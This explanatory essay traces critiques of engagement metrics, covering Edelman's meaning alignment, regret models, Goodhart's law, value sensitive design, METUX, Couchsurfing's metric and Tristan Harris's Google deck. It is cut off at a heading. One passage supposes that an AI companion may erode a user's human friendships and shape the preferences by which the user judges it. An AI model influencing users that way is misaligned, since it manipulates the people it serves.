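# From Time Well Spent to Meaning Alignment: Designing Technology Around What People Find Meaningful

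## What engagement measures, and what its critics wanted to measure instead

Engagement is how much people use a product, measured by clicks, comments, return visits and minutes watched. Companies that run social networks and video sites use it to decide what to show people and which software changes to keep. For nearly two decades, a loose group of designers, philosophers and computer scientists has objected that heavy use is weak evidence that a product benefits people. They would rather judge technology by whether it helps people live in ways they find meaningful. One of them, Joe Edelman, a former chief technology officer of the hospitality network Couchsurfing, has spent years trying to define "meaningful" precisely enough to measure.

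### How companies optimise a feed

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* explains that almost every platform ranks posts by engagement because it can be measured immediately, by whether a user did anything with each item in the feed. Companies ultimately want revenue and users who will still be around next year, but neither changes visibly when one post is placed above another. Another essay from the Institute adds that engagement is also commercially useful, because session length and return visits represent attention that the company can sell to advertisers.

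Engineers first choose a signal, then train a model to predict it. YouTube's signal is expected watch time, Twitter's combined the ways a user can interact with a tweet, and TikTok's appears to mix likes, comments and play time. When someone opens the app, a quick filter cuts the available items to a few hundred. The model estimates how likely the user is to engage with each one, and the software sorts them by that estimate, with adjustments for things like variety. The estimate rests mostly on what similar users did with similar posts. Past behaviour is by far the richest input. The Knight First Amendment Institute calculates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves a record of over half a million videos.

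Finally, the company adjusts the product and checks the result with an A/B test, in which a random group of users gets the new version and engineers compare their behaviour with everyone else's. These tests are much better at catching a change that makes people close the app the next day than one that people come to resent over six months, because few tests run that long. Facebook ran a long test on notifications and found that sending more of them raised engagement at first but lowered it over a year.

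Companies sometimes ask people what they thought of a video, but YouTube researchers explained in 2016 that they trained their recommender on completed views instead of thumbs-up clicks and surveys because they had orders of magnitude more views to learn from. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) says recommenders are still trained on clicks and views, and argues that such data over-represents fast, emotional reactions.

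### Revealed preference and a regretted evening

A woman might open an app at nine to answer an old friend who has asked how she is doing, but notice a video first and watch until eleven. She might then send the friend a thumbs-up and go to bed annoyed with herself. By its own measures, the company would count the two-hour session and the sent message as a success.

Economists have long inferred what people want from what they choose, for example that someone who watched something wanted to watch it. They call these inferred wants revealed preferences. Paul Samuelson introduced the idea in 1938 and warned in the same paper that it did not address the problem of welfare. *Values, Preferences, Meaningful Choice* (Edelman, 2021) opens its case against revealed preference with that warning. Another draft by Edelman from the same year describes engagement metrics as revealed preferences added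 up.

Edelman also sets out the strengths of revealed preference, which has outlived many critics. Anyone can check what people chose. Choosing forces people to settle their priorities in a way that talking about them doesn't. Choices also reflect local knowledge that no designer has. Finally, relying on choices guards against paternalism, because if the woman's choices don't settle what is good for her, somebody else may step in and decide. He replies that people can know best about their own lives even if not every click is their final judgment about what is good for them.

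He complains that the record mixes choices of very different quality. A purchase made under social pressure and later regretted counts the same as one made after long thought. The record also omits options that nobody could choose alone. In one of Edelman's examples, Alex would move to another city if his friends moved too. Since no one can arrange this, they all stay, and the record shows staying as their preference. The woman on her sofa may be in a similar position if her friends are all at home watching videos too.

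Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, turned the regretted evening into a model. Their starting point is a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host who concludes that the guest would like a refill may be right, or may be making things worse. In the model each user has a reflective self, whose judgement counts as the user's real interest, and an impulsive self, who simply takes the next item if it appeals. Let $\bar{v}$ be the average worth of a video to the reflective self, $W$ the worth of whatever else she could be doing, $q$ the chance after each video that she still wants more, and $p$ the chance that a video triggers an impulsive move to the next. She gets $1/(1-q)$ worthwhile videos on average, and then impulse holds her for another $p/(1-p)$. The expected net value of the session is

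$$\frac{\bar{v}-W}{1-q} - W\,\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

For example, if $\bar{v}=2$ and $W=1$, she gains one unit from each worthwhile video and loses one from each impulsive video after that.

| Version of the feed | Worthwhile videos | Impulsive videos afterwards | Session length | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point ($p=0.5$) | 10 | 1 | 11 | +9 |
| Videos that stay interesting for longer ($p=0.5$) | 18 | 1 | 19 | +17 |
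| Videos that are harder to stop ($p=0.9$) | 10 | 9 | 19 | +1 |
| Harder still ($p=0.95$) | 10 | 19 | 29 | −9 |

An A/B test on session length could not distinguish the +17 feed from the +1 feed. With the +1 feed, she keeps coming back because the app is still worth opening on average, yet roughly four evenings in ten leave her worse off. With the −9 feed, her reflective self stops opening the app at all. Kleinberg and colleagues wanted to explain this "cold turkey" pattern, in which engagement climbs steadily and then the heaviest user deletes the account. The company in their model wants users to be happy but fails because it assumes their behaviour reveals their preferences.

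*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) separates deliberation from impulse more sharply. In its model, users decide deliberately whether to engage with a recommendation, but impulse alone determines how long they stay. If that is roughly right, time spent is a particularly poor measure.

Models like these show how engagement and welfare can diverge, but not how often they do, and the evidence on that is mixed. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared Twitter's engagement ranking with a reverse-chronological feed in a pre-registered audit. The ranking amplified emotionally charged posts hostile to the other political side, and users did not prefer the political tweets it picked for them. This is direct evidence of a gap between engagement and welfare, but only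 for political tweets on one platform. By contrast, *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) cites a large field experiment by Donnelly and colleagues in which personalised rankings produced substantial, if uneven, gains for consumers over a uniform bestseller list. Ranking also solves a real problem. Instagram reported that users missed 70% of the posts in their feeds before it introduced its algorithm in 2016. Kleinberg and colleagues' account allows for both results, because it distinguishes content that is like chips, which people consume more of than they want to, from content that is like salad, for which optimising engagement is fine.

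The argument is weaker where Kleinberg and colleagues stipulate that the reflective self is the one to please. The woman's annoyance at eleven o'clock could have several sources. She may have missed something that matters to her, or she may merely have absorbed the idea that adults shouldn't watch videos all evening. Regret alone doesn't distinguish these cases, and Edelman's vocabulary is largely an attempt to do so.

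### Preferences, goals, norms and sources of meaning

The thumbs-up she sent to her friend is a convenient test case.

A preference is a ranking of options, and it doesn't include the reason for the ranking. If a user chooses the next video over the message box, the recorded choice is the same whether she was tired or delighted.

A goal is an outcome a person wants. Hers is for her friend to get a reply, and the thumbs-up achieves it. In his lecture *Practical Techniques to Align Markets, Recommenders, Social Networks, and Organizations*, Edelman observes that people would speed up or delegate the pursuit of a goal if they could. She, for example, would happily have let the phone send the thumbs-up for her.

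A norm is a shared rule or expectation, for example that friends answer each other the same day. The thumbs-up satisfies this norm too. In Edelman's terms, someone who replies only to be seen as a good friend has taken on the goal of complying with a norm.

A source of meaning is a way of living and choosing that a person has found worthwhile in itself. Edelman also calls this a "value", though that word can suggest slogans and moral causes. Suppose that the woman values being honest with this friend. *What the Hell are Values* describes how such a value might start. Someone with a worry to get off their chest tries honesty as a tactic and notices that the friendship feels closer. In time, they stop treating honesty as a tactic, and it becomes how they want to be with friends. If the woman values honesty in this way, her thumbs-up was a failure, because her friend asked how she was and she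 didn't say.

Edelman claims that a source of meaning shows up in a person's attentional policies, the things they look for when choosing. "Honesty" is too vague to be an attentional policy, but "notice what I feel about each thing we discuss, and let it show" is specific enough. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) adds a condition from the philosopher Charles Taylor, that these criteria must not be merely instrumental. A driver watches the road only to avoid crashing, so watching the road doesn't qualify. Someone who is open with a friend may also benefit from it, but they see openness as part of a good friendship.

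To tell the two apart, Edelman suggests asking what would happen if the benefits vanished, or if a clone could do the job. Most people would let the clone watch the road but would want to have the conversation with the friend themselves. He also asks whether the reasons for a policy all lead to one outcome or go in many directions. A man in Edelman's June 2021 draft is honest because he believes honesty will save democracy. His reason fails the test because it is a theory about consequences for everyone else.

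Edelman reports that these tests almost always agree with one another, but he bases this on his own experience and gives no data. He also concedes that this information requires more introspection than a purchase record and is much harder to verify. The later work on values cards, each a short written record of one source of meaning, is an attempt to collect it anyway.

### Why a measure fails once it becomes the target

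A critic who finds a better signal than clicks still has to optimise it, and earlier improvements went wrong at that stage. In 2012 YouTube announced that its video suggestions had been rewarding clicks, and therefore misleading thumbnails, and that it would now favour videos people kept watching. The change was sensible, but by the time Fortune (2019) reported on the company's next idea, "quality watch time", critics inside and outside YouTube were saying that watch time had rewarded outlandish and offensive videos.

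The general pattern is called Goodhart's law. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) traces it to the economist Charles Goodhart, who in 1975 described how monetary measures broke down after central banks adopted them as targets. Marilyn Strathern gave the law its popular wording in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Part of the explanation is selection. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) writes the measure as $M = G + \xi$, the true goal plus an error. Let $M$ be watch time and $G$ the worth of a video to its viewers; $\xi$ is whatever else keeps people watching, such as outrage or a withheld ending. $M$ and $G$ may be closely correlated across ordinary videos, but a feed shows the top of the ranking, and a video can get there through a high $G$ or an extremely high $\xi$. If errors follow a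 normal distribution, extreme ones are rare and ranking by $M$ does little harm. If the errors have a fatter tail than $G$, videos with extreme errors fill the top of the ranking, where a higher $M$ goes with a lower $G$.

Any proxy leaves something out, and people who gain from a higher score will look for the easiest way to raise it, which often exploits the omission. In his lecture, Edelman imagines a chain of bars that wants to be good for relaxing with friends, so it measures smiles per hour. One branch hires a comedian, another puts a drug in the air, and a third stops inviting back guests whose friends don't smile.

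Any proxy can be gamed, but some may still be useful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) finds that the result of optimizing a proxy depends heavily on how its error relates to the goal, and suggests that combining several measures may help. Asking people directly what they want has problems too. When Milli and colleagues explored ranking tweets by users' stated preferences, anger and partisan hostility fell, but the feed may have shown people more of what they already agreed with. Measures of meaning deserve the same suspicion. Edelman argues that his are much harder to manipulate because a person must connect the value to real experiences of living by it, but no advertising revenue depended on these measures when he made that argument.

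### The same question in AI

AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems pursue what is good for people, has inherited this difficulty. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method, Klingefjord and colleagues describe how paid workers compare a language model's answers. Developers then train a second model to predict the workers' judgments as a score, and adjust the language model to raise that score. Feeds are built in the same way, with watch time in place of approval. A considered comparison is surely a better signal than a swipe, though the worker is usually not the person who will live with the advice. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) groups the two systems together because both treat preferences as the thing to satisfy and keep no record of the reasons behind them. The paper proposes using "thick models of value" instead,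 which are structured representations of values and norms, including attentional policies. It concedes that this approach is still mostly theoretical. The moral graph, a record of which values people judge wiser than others, is one attempt to put it into practice.

### Timeline

The entries for 2008 and 2012 rest on Edelman's own account in his lecture.

- 2008: Joe Edelman is working at Couchsurfing, where the team tries to maximise the meaningful time that members spend with each other.
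- 2012 and after: Alarmed by the hours of screen time that Facebook's News Feed and YouTube have added to people's days, Edelman co-founds Time Well Spent with the technology critic Tristan Harris and others. It later becomes the Center for Humane Technology.
- 2018: Facebook introduces "meaningful social interactions" into its ranking of posts.
- 2019: The Psychology of Technology Institute's *Choices, Values, and Interfaces* (2019) describes Edelman as teaching courses in "Human Systems" to designers around the world.
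- 2021: Edelman, now at the School for Social Design, drafts his case for attentional policies as an alternative to revealed preference.
- 2024: Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Edelman, writing from the Meaning Alignment Institute, propose the moral graph as a target for training AI models.
- 2025: Edelman and a large group of academic co-authors extend the argument in *Full-Stack Alignment* from AI models to companies, markets and democratic institutions.

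## Value sensitive design and positive computing

Computer scientists were trying to build human values into software long before people complained about Facebook's News Feed. Batya Friedman, a professor at the University of Washington, began developing an approach called value sensitive design in the early 1990s. Friedman, Kahn and Borning gave a full account of it in *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems* (2006). They define a value as anything a person or group considers important in life, and their examples include friendship, clean air and morning tea. In practice they concentrate on values with moral weight, such as privacy and fairness, which a system can violate even if it is easy to use. They borrow an example from the usability expert Jakob Nielsen, in which a program detects benefit fraud by asking applicants many personal questions and checking the answers for inconsistencies.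 Applicants could reasonably object to the program even if it passed every usability test.

### Three kinds of investigation

In a conceptual investigation, designers work out whom a system affects, which values are at stake and what those values mean. They look for "indirect stakeholders", people who don't use the system but are affected by it, such as patients whose medical records system is used only by doctors, hospitals and insurers. Friedman and her co-authors define trust, for example, as believing that others won't harm you when you are vulnerable to them. A well-known report on computer security had used "trust" to mean that a system performs as expected, and an engineer working from that definition would build something quite different.

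An empirical investigation studies the people involved, through interviews, surveys, experiments or observation. A technical investigation studies the technology. For example, a video link between offices can show colleagues clearly or as a blur. A clear image makes it easier for the group to know who is in, but gives each person less privacy.

In value sensitive design, designers are supposed to move back and forth between conceptual, empirical and technical investigations. One project put live video of a nearby plaza on large screens in windowless offices, because research had linked views of nature to lower stress. The office workers might well benefit, but the people crossing the plaza, especially women, might not want strangers watching them. Measuring how much the office workers used or liked their screens would not have revealed this concern.

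### Redesigning the browser's cookie controls

A cookie is a small file that a website stores in a visitor's browser, often to recognise the visitor later. Third-party cookies come from another company, such as an advertiser. In 2000 the US Federal Trade Commission reported that 59% of the websites that collected identifying information neither told users nor asked for their consent. In a Harris poll the same year, 88% of users said they wanted sites to ask.

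Friedman, the computer scientist Edward Felten and their colleagues began with the concept of informed consent. They drew on the Belmont Report, a set of American principles for protecting research subjects, and arrived at five criteria:

- **Disclosure:** the user gets accurate information about likely benefits and harms.
- **Comprehension:** the user understands it.
- **Voluntariness:** nobody controls or coerces the decision.
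- **Competence:** the user has the mental, emotional and physical capacities needed to consent.
- **Agreement:** the user has a clear chance to accept or decline, and can withdraw later.

Millett, Friedman and Felten, in *Cookies and web browser design*, then used criteria like these to audit five years of Netscape Navigator and Internet Explorer, starting in 1995. Cookies had become more visible and users had more ways to refuse them, but the audit identified six remaining problems. In 1999, as in 1995, a newly installed browser accepted every cookie without notifying the user. The information users could find did not cover the harm or good a particular cookie might do. Internet Explorer users who wanted to refuse third-party cookies had to decline them one at a time.

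The team next modified Mozilla, the open-source version of Netscape's browser. They added a sidebar that listed each cookie as a site set it, with third-party cookies in red and the rest in green. A user could ignore the sidebar, or click an entry to read about that cookie and manage it.

Early versions supported consent at the expense of usability, and testing led the team to add a sixth criterion, minimal distraction. People who face constant requests about trivial matters may stop paying attention before an important one arrives. If the requests become a nuisance, people accept or decline by rote, as some now do when they click "accept all" on every cookie banner.

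The project shows that a moral concept can generate specific software requirements, and that testing can improve the concept. It doesn't show that the sidebar helped people make better decisions, since Friedman and colleagues call the project a proof of concept and give no figures on what users understood or chose. Informed consent was also an unusually convenient value to work with, because research ethicists had spent decades spelling it out in documents such as the Belmont Report, and no comparable document exists for a value like friendship.

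### Who picks the values?

The 2006 account lists 13 values that designers should consider: human welfare, ownership and property, privacy, freedom from bias, universal usability, trust, autonomy, informed consent, accountability, courtesy, identity, calmness and environmental sustainability. It describes the list as an incomplete prompt and names some omissions, including love, humour and friendship. Still, a busy designer who works from the list is likely to identify values that are on it and may miss others.

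*Values as Lived Experience*, a 2009 paper by Christopher Le Dantec, Erika Poole and Susan Wyche, argued, among other complaints, that designers who classify values before doing fieldwork may miss what people in a particular place care about, and that fieldwork should come first. A University of Washington class on value sensitive design assigned the paper that year, for a session on what the method lacked or got wrong. In *The value of values*, Halloran, Hornecker and colleagues made a similar case from three of their own projects, in which values emerged and changed as the work went on. They objected to starting from generic values and to assuming that values stay constant.

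The cookie project is open to this criticism. Its designers chose informed consent because it interested them, and testing could refine the concept but was unlikely to replace it with something users cared about more. UrbanSim, a simulation of land use and transport that Alan Borning, one of the 2006 co-authors, developed with colleagues, offers a better answer. Its designers committed to fairness, accountability and democracy, but kept those separate from what local people might value. Residents could pick the indicators that mattered to them, such as how much rural land a plan would build over. Some wanted walkable neighbourhoods, and modelling journeys on foot required a much finer map than modelling car journeys, so values the designers hadn't chosen changed the engineering. Residents still had to pick from indicators the designers supplied.

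The critics also disputed whether any values are universal. Friedman and her co-authors had claimed that some are, based on psychological and anthropological research. For example, Inuit families in an igloo have no separate rooms, but they do have conventions that protect some privacy. Friedman and her co-authors concede that the more concretely a value is described, the more cultures differ on it. This seems right, but it makes the claim less useful in practice, because a designer can't decide whether to include a door just from knowing that everyone values privacy.

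In 2012 Borning himself argued, with Michael Muller, that the method claimed too much and that this was discouraging others from using it. They proposed that its advocates accept a plurality of values, explain where their lists of values come from, and let readers hear more from both participants and researchers. Friedman, Hendry and colleagues (2020), in *The future of value sensitive design*, replied that many of these changes had since become part of the method. Researchers now often include a "Researcher Stance" section disclosing their background, their relation to the participants and their own relevant values. Friedman, Hendry and Borning (2017), in *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods*, also want designers to justify which groups they include and which they leave out. These improvements make the designer's influence easier to see but leave most of it in place.

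By October 2017, a Google Scholar search for "value sensitive design" returned over 3,500 works. Companies have been slower to take it up, and in 2020 Friedman and colleagues wrote that much remained to be done before industry adopted the method widely and meaningfully. They also left open how to tell whether it was improving computing practice and what baseline data researchers should collect. That these questions remain open after nearly thirty years puts the method at a disadvantage against engagement, which any company can measure quickly.

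Friedman has also applied the approach to AI. In 2018 she and the linguist Emily Bender proposed "data statements", which document whose language a dataset contains and who labelled it. A developer can then see which speakers a language system may serve badly, including people who will never use it.

### Positive computing and the METUX model

Rafael Calvo, an engineer, and Dorian Peters, a designer, started from psychology instead of moral philosophy. Their 2014 book *Positive Computing* argued that software designers should use research on wellbeing in the way they already used research on perception and memory. In 2018 they and the psychologist Richard Ryan published METUX, short for "Motivation, Engagement and Thriving in User Experience". ("Engagement" here means a user's involvement in an activity, not clicks and minutes.)

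The METUX model is based on self-determination theory, which Richard Ryan and Edward Deci developed. According to the theory, people do well when they satisfy three basic needs. Autonomy means acting willingly and in line with one's own goals and values, competence means feeling capable, and relatedness means feeling connected to others. METUX applies the three needs separately to six spheres of experience, because an app can support a need in one sphere and frustrate it in another.

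Suppose that a man uses YouTube to learn the guitar. A designer using METUX might ask the following questions.

| Sphere | What it covers | Questions about the guitarist |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Why he starts using it | Did he want lessons, or did he feel he had to join? |
| Interface | Operating the app | Can he easily slow a video down or turn autoplay off? |
| Task | What he does in the app | Can he find a lesson at his level and follow it? |
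| Behaviour | The wider activity the app serves | Is he playing better, or watching lessons instead of practising? |
| Life | His life as a whole | Does he now play with friends, or does he go to bed too late? |
| Society | Effects beyond the user | What happens to local guitar teachers, or to the family next door? |

Autoplay shows why the spheres matter. It makes the next lesson effortless to reach, so it may do well in the task sphere. But if he never puts the phone down and picks up the guitar, it may do badly in the behaviour sphere, even though watch time would rise whether or not he plays.

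METUX comes with questionnaires for several of the spheres, so a company could track need satisfaction alongside its usual metrics. The answers get harder to interpret further down the table. People can say fairly reliably whether a menu confused them, but if they feel more connected to others this year, the cause may be YouTube or a new job.

Calvo, Peters, Ryan and the philosopher Karina Vold used the model in 2020 to examine an AI video recommender. They argued that people tend to treat its suggestions as an impartial extension of their own wishes, although the algorithm also serves the interests of third parties. In *Why human–AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025), Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues use the basic psychological needs from self-determination theory to think about people who form lasting relationships with AI systems. An AI companion that comforts someone now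 may make it harder for them to keep up human friendships, and it may also shape the preferences by which they judge it. The paper is conceptual and doesn't test a product.

### How sources of meaning differ

One guitarist wants to accompany his grandmother when she sings, and he listens for when she slows down or forgets a line. Another loves working alone on a hard passage until she can hear each note separately. Both might report high autonomy and competence, and a designer using METUX would then have little reason to treat them differently. But he needs simple chords in his grandmother's key, while she needs close-ups of a player's left hand. Joe Edelman would record what each of them attends to while playing as part of a source of meaning. METUX measures whether an activity meets needs that everyone shares, whereas Edelman wants to know which way of doing it a particular person finds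 worthwhile.

Value sensitive design also differs from Edelman's approach in what interviewers try to learn. Friedman and her co-authors recommend asking people "Why?" repeatedly. In their example, an older person is uneasy about a home monitoring system. She doesn't mind her family knowing that she has visitors, but she doesn't want them to know who the visitors are. Asked why, she says that she might have a new friend, and it's none of their business. The researcher has learned something about privacy, which designers can now protect. An interviewer following Edelman would probably keep going and ask what she hopes to have with this friend, and what she pays attention to when they are together. The later values cards record answers of that kind. The two interview styles are similar, but that alone isn't evidence that Edelman took his from Friedman.

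Edelman's question gives a deeper view of one person's life, but it can leave out everyone else. A photographer may find meaning in filming strangers in a plaza, and a careful record of what the photographer attends to could omit the strangers' objections. Friedman's concept of indirect stakeholders is meant to include such people. She and her co-authors also hope that people will one day judge systems poor, and designers negligent, for disregarding human values, as they already do when a system is unreliable. That standard makes sense for privacy, but it would be odd to call a designer negligent because an app didn't help someone play for his grandmother.

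### Calm technology and persuasive technology

Other designers questioned whether technology should compete for attention at all. In the 1990s, Mark Weiser and John Seely Brown of Xerox PARC described "calm technology", which stays at the edge of a person's attention until needed. Their best-known example was a plastic string that hung from a motor and twitched with the traffic on the office network, so that people could sense a busy day without looking at a screen. In 2001, Lars Hallnäs and Johan Redström proposed "slow technology" for objects that give people time to reflect instead of saving them time. In 2005, Phoebe Sengers and colleagues proposed "reflective design", which was meant to help designers and users notice the assumptions built into a product. All three approaches allow for aims other than efficiency, but they leave open which aims a given person would choose.

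The psychologist B.J. Fogg taught students at Stanford how to change people's behaviour. In his 2009 behaviour model, a person acts when motivation, ability and a trigger coincide. A designer who wants people to open an app more often can leave their motivation alone, reduce the effort to one tap, and send a notification when they are likely to be holding their phones. The same technique can remind someone to take their medicine. Fogg's 2003 book on persuasive technology included a chapter on ethics, but in his model the designer chooses the target behaviour at the start, with no check on whether the user would agree with the choice.

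Jameson, Berendt and colleagues (2014) concluded in *Choice Architecture for Human-Computer Interaction* that their field had learned a great deal about influencing users but had much less solid knowledge about helping them choose for themselves. Tristan Harris had studied persuasive technology at Stanford, so when he began his campaign against attention-grabbing software, he was criticising techniques he had learned there.

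## Couchsurfing's measure of good time and the Time Well Spent campaign

Harris and his fellow campaigners often cited Couchsurfing as a company that had measured something better than attention. It matched travellers with locals who would put them up, often on a couch. Joe Edelman developed its metrics while working with Casey Fenton, who ran the organisation. In his lecture *Practical Techniques to Align Markets, Recommenders, Social Networks, and Organizations*, Edelman contrasts these metrics with the usual counts of transactions.

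### Net orchestrated conviviality

Max Stossel, a poet and one of the people behind Time Well Spent, explained to a writer for the Garrison Institute how Couchsurfing calculated its measure, "net orchestrated conviviality". Couchsurfing estimated how many hours a guest and a host had spent together from the number of nights the guest stayed. It asked both of them to rate the experience on a numerical scale, which gave a figure for "positive hours". Then it subtracted the time people had spent making arrangements on the website, because that time was a loss to their lives. (The article words the subtraction backwards, so that a good visit would lower the score, but Stossel's explanation leaves little doubt about what he meant.)

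Suppose that a guest and a host spend $h$ hours together, that the guest rates the visit $g$ and the host rates it $k$, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and that the two of them spend $s$ hours on the site. One way to write the score is

$$h\,(g+k) - s.$$

Stossel doesn't explain how a rating became a weight, or whether the company counted the guest's and host's hours separately, as this version does.

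In three invented cases, Ana stays three nights with Marek and they get on well, Ben stays one awkward night with someone else, and Chloe writes to a dozen hosts without finding a place to stay. The example assumes that guests and hosts spend four hours together per night.

| Invented figures | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated hours together | 12 | 4 | 0 |
| Guest's rating | 0.9 | 0.4 | none |
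| Host's rating | 0.7 | 0.3 | none |
| Good hours, guest plus host | 19.2 | 2.8 | 0 |
| Hours on the site, guest plus hosts | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Net score | +13.2 | −3.2 | −6 |

The total is +4. If a better search page halved everyone's time on the site and left the visits unchanged, the total would rise to +13. A company that counted visits would still count two, and a company that counted time on site would see its main number fall by half and probably cancel the new page. Unlike most web engineers, Couchsurfing's had a reason to get people off the website.

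### What the score leaves out

Couchsurfing's formula probably overstates how much good the site did, because it doesn't subtract the value of what hosts and guests would otherwise have done. Stossel said that the score represented net hours that would never have existed without Couchsurfing. The visit itself would not have happened, but Ana might have stayed in a hostel and played cards with strangers, and Marek might have seen his brother. Kleinberg and colleagues' model of the regretted evening does subtract the value of whatever else the user could be doing. To correct its formula, Couchsurfing would have needed a comparison group, such as travellers whose requests happened to go unanswered.

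The company also guessed the hours from the number of nights. Marek might work night shifts and barely see his guest. This method also meant the company could have raised the score by nudging people towards longer visits, at least until the ratings fell.

Ratings have problems too. Someone who has just eaten Marek's breakfast may feel mean giving him a low mark. On a scale that stops at zero, a frightening night can't score lower than a dull one. Even if the scale ran below zero, enough pleasant evenings would cancel out a frightening one, so a company that cared about safety would need a separate limit on frightening nights. Marek's flatmate, who has to queue for the bathroom, isn't asked for a rating, although Batya Friedman would have called him an indirect stakeholder and asked for his view.

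Couchsurfing was unusually easy to measure in this way. A visit has a beginning and an end, two people can report on it separately, and the good part happens away from the screen. Someone who looks at Instagram for four minutes in a queue has no comparable event to rate. YouTube's benefits come during the time people spend on the site, so a measure can't simply subtract that time as a loss.

### After the venture capital

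Couchsurfing could use a metric like this partly because its income from donations didn't depend on how long anyone looked at a screen. Members could make an optional contribution when they verified their address with a credit card, and The Magazine reports that donations grew from $3,500 in 2004 to nearly $2 million in 2010. But expenses grew faster than revenue, and the organisation began to lose money.

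Couchsurfing then became a for-profit B Corporation, a form meant to hold a firm responsible to more people than its shareholders. According to the P2P Foundation, it had about three million members at the time and took $7.6 million in venture capital as part of the change, and its directors promised to keep it free. Some members resisted. Schöpf's *The Commodification of the Couch* treats the episode as a struggle over turning a shared resource into a commodity.

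It is unclear what happened to the metric. Edelman writes on his home page that his metrics guided the company, but he doesn't name a decision that they changed or give a score for any year. The new owners may well have dropped the metric, because investors who expect a return have less reason than donors to value a member who logs off quickly, but this is a guess based on their incentives. Couchsurfing is not proof that the metric worked or that investment ended its use.

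### A slide deck at Google

Tristan Harris had learned at his own company that a product with a good purpose can end up being judged by a bad measure. In a talk to Stanford students, *Making Technology Less Manipulative* (Harris, 2017), he described Apture, a start-up he founded to help people learn about things they came across while reading online. But publishers such as *The Economist* bought the software because it kept readers on their websites for longer. With four million dollars of other people's money and a team of 12, Harris found it hard to admit that his purpose differed from the publishers' reason for buying. He finally did so in "Doubt Club", a confidential group of founders who had nowhere else to say that they weren't sure what they were doing.

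His accounts of this period don't quite match. In The Atlantic's profile of him, which appears in getAbstract's *The Binge Breaker*, he insists he avoided persuasive tactics at Apture, but at Stanford he said the company had used plenty of small ones.

Google bought Apture in 2011, and Harris joined the Gmail team. He recalls colleagues discussing whether the screen should bounce when people scrolled, but nobody asking when email made a real difference to anyone's life. After a year he decided to leave, and in 2013 he put his worries into slides called "A Call to Minimize Distraction and Respect Users' Attention". The psychologist Paul Marsden later published a transcript in *Google’s Vision doc for digital wellbeing (deck and transcript)*.

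Harris began with the objection that users make their own choices. He replied that they don't always, because people have weaknesses that a product can amplify. He named five weaknesses and suggested something designers could do about each.

| Weakness | Harris's example | What he wanted designers to do |
|---|---|---|
| Bad forecasting | "Watch a related video" can mean being awake at 3 a.m. | Help people foresee what a click will cost them |
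| Intermittent rewards | Refreshing an inbox is like pulling the lever of a slot machine | Cut down on unpredictable rewards |
| Fear of loss | People keep checking in case one message is urgent | Give them confidence that they can disconnect without missing it |
| Fast thinking | Scrolling is so easy that nobody stops to decide | Leave enough friction for a pause |
| Stress | Reading email puts the body on alert, and stressed people give in to urges | Create calmer states of mind |

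Harris made some strong claims with little evidence, such as that people stop breathing when they read email. The deck's economic argument is better. Successful products compete by exploiting these weaknesses, so a company that stops will lose ground to one that doesn't. He called this an arms race and a tragedy of the commons, in which people's time is the shared resource.

Harris concluded that start-ups were too small to help, and that change had to come from a firm that set standards for millions of people. Google set the rules for notifications on more than half of the world's mobile phones. It could send fewer notifications, hold back the unimportant ones, and bundle messages into digests by default. In its own offices, it already kept unhealthy snacks in jars, slightly out of sight. Harris also asked for a team to set ethical standards for design, as another team had done for the look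 of Google's products.

Harris sent the slides to about ten people and expected to lose his job. By his own account, 150 colleagues had the file open at once the next morning and 450 later that day, and people raised it with Larry Page, Google's co-founder, in three meetings. According to the transcript, an internal group for "attention-respectful Googlers" had more than 1,500 members. An executive gave Harris a place in his lab, where Harris spent three years studying ethical persuasion as a "design ethicist", a title he chose himself.

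The proposals were sensible but are harder to build than they look. "Let it wait, unless it's important" works only if the phone can identify what is important. A digest at six o'clock suits someone who is trying to write but badly fails someone whose father is in hospital. The phone would need some information about each person's reasons, which were Edelman's subject.

### Menus and the choices they hide

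Edelman analyzed the same screens using theories of choice. His "Choicemaking and the Interface" (2014) argues that we can learn from economics and philosophy what information a person needs to choose well. It argues that current menus don't provide this information, and so lead people towards choices that they regret and that isolate them. A menu here is any set of options that an interface presents, including a row of buttons or a notification.

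One of Harris's slides shows a notification telling a user that a friend has tagged a photo of her, with the options "See photo" and "Go to Notifications". Harris thought an honest version would ask whether she wanted to interrupt what she was doing and spend the next 20 minutes on Facebook. Instead, she sees a small, certain reward with no mention of the time it will take, so she taps. As the Psychology of Technology Institute explains in its account of Edelman's ideas, nobody who logs in to Facebook learns how unlikely the visit is to bring the rest or connection they came for.

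The menu is isolating because both options on the notification are things she can do alone and immediately. Meeting the friend who took the photo might be better, but only if he is free this week and would like to see her, and the menu doesn't show either. Edelman's later lecture extends this problem to recommender systems, which mostly observe people when they are alone. The profile they build of a person therefore reflects what she clicks on alone, not what she would choose with her friends, and the next menu offers even more solitary options.

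Harris suggested one such fix, in which Facebook would replace the "Comment" button on a controversial post with a "Let's Meet" button so that people could have the argument in person. nessup, a commenter on Hacker News who otherwise sympathised with Harris, called his solutions terrible and asked why a company that depends on attention would do this. nessup thought it would be more useful to tell people to take their business elsewhere.

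That objection applies to Edelman too, but he and Harris also differ about what has gone wrong. According to the Psychology of Technology Institute, Edelman thinks even severe addiction can be a "desperate choice", made in a bad situation or out of a misunderstanding. On this view, better options and better information should help a great deal. Harris doubts that knowing more helps much. He likes to cite Daniel Kahneman, who won a Nobel prize for his work on errors of judgement and admitted that he still made them.

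An experiment could help settle this. Facebook could print "usually about 20 minutes" under "See photo" for a random half of its users, and ask everyone the next day whether they were glad they had tapped. If the users who saw the estimate tapped less and regretted less, the menu was the problem. If they tapped and regretted as much as before, Harris's more pessimistic view would look more plausible.

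### Two desserts

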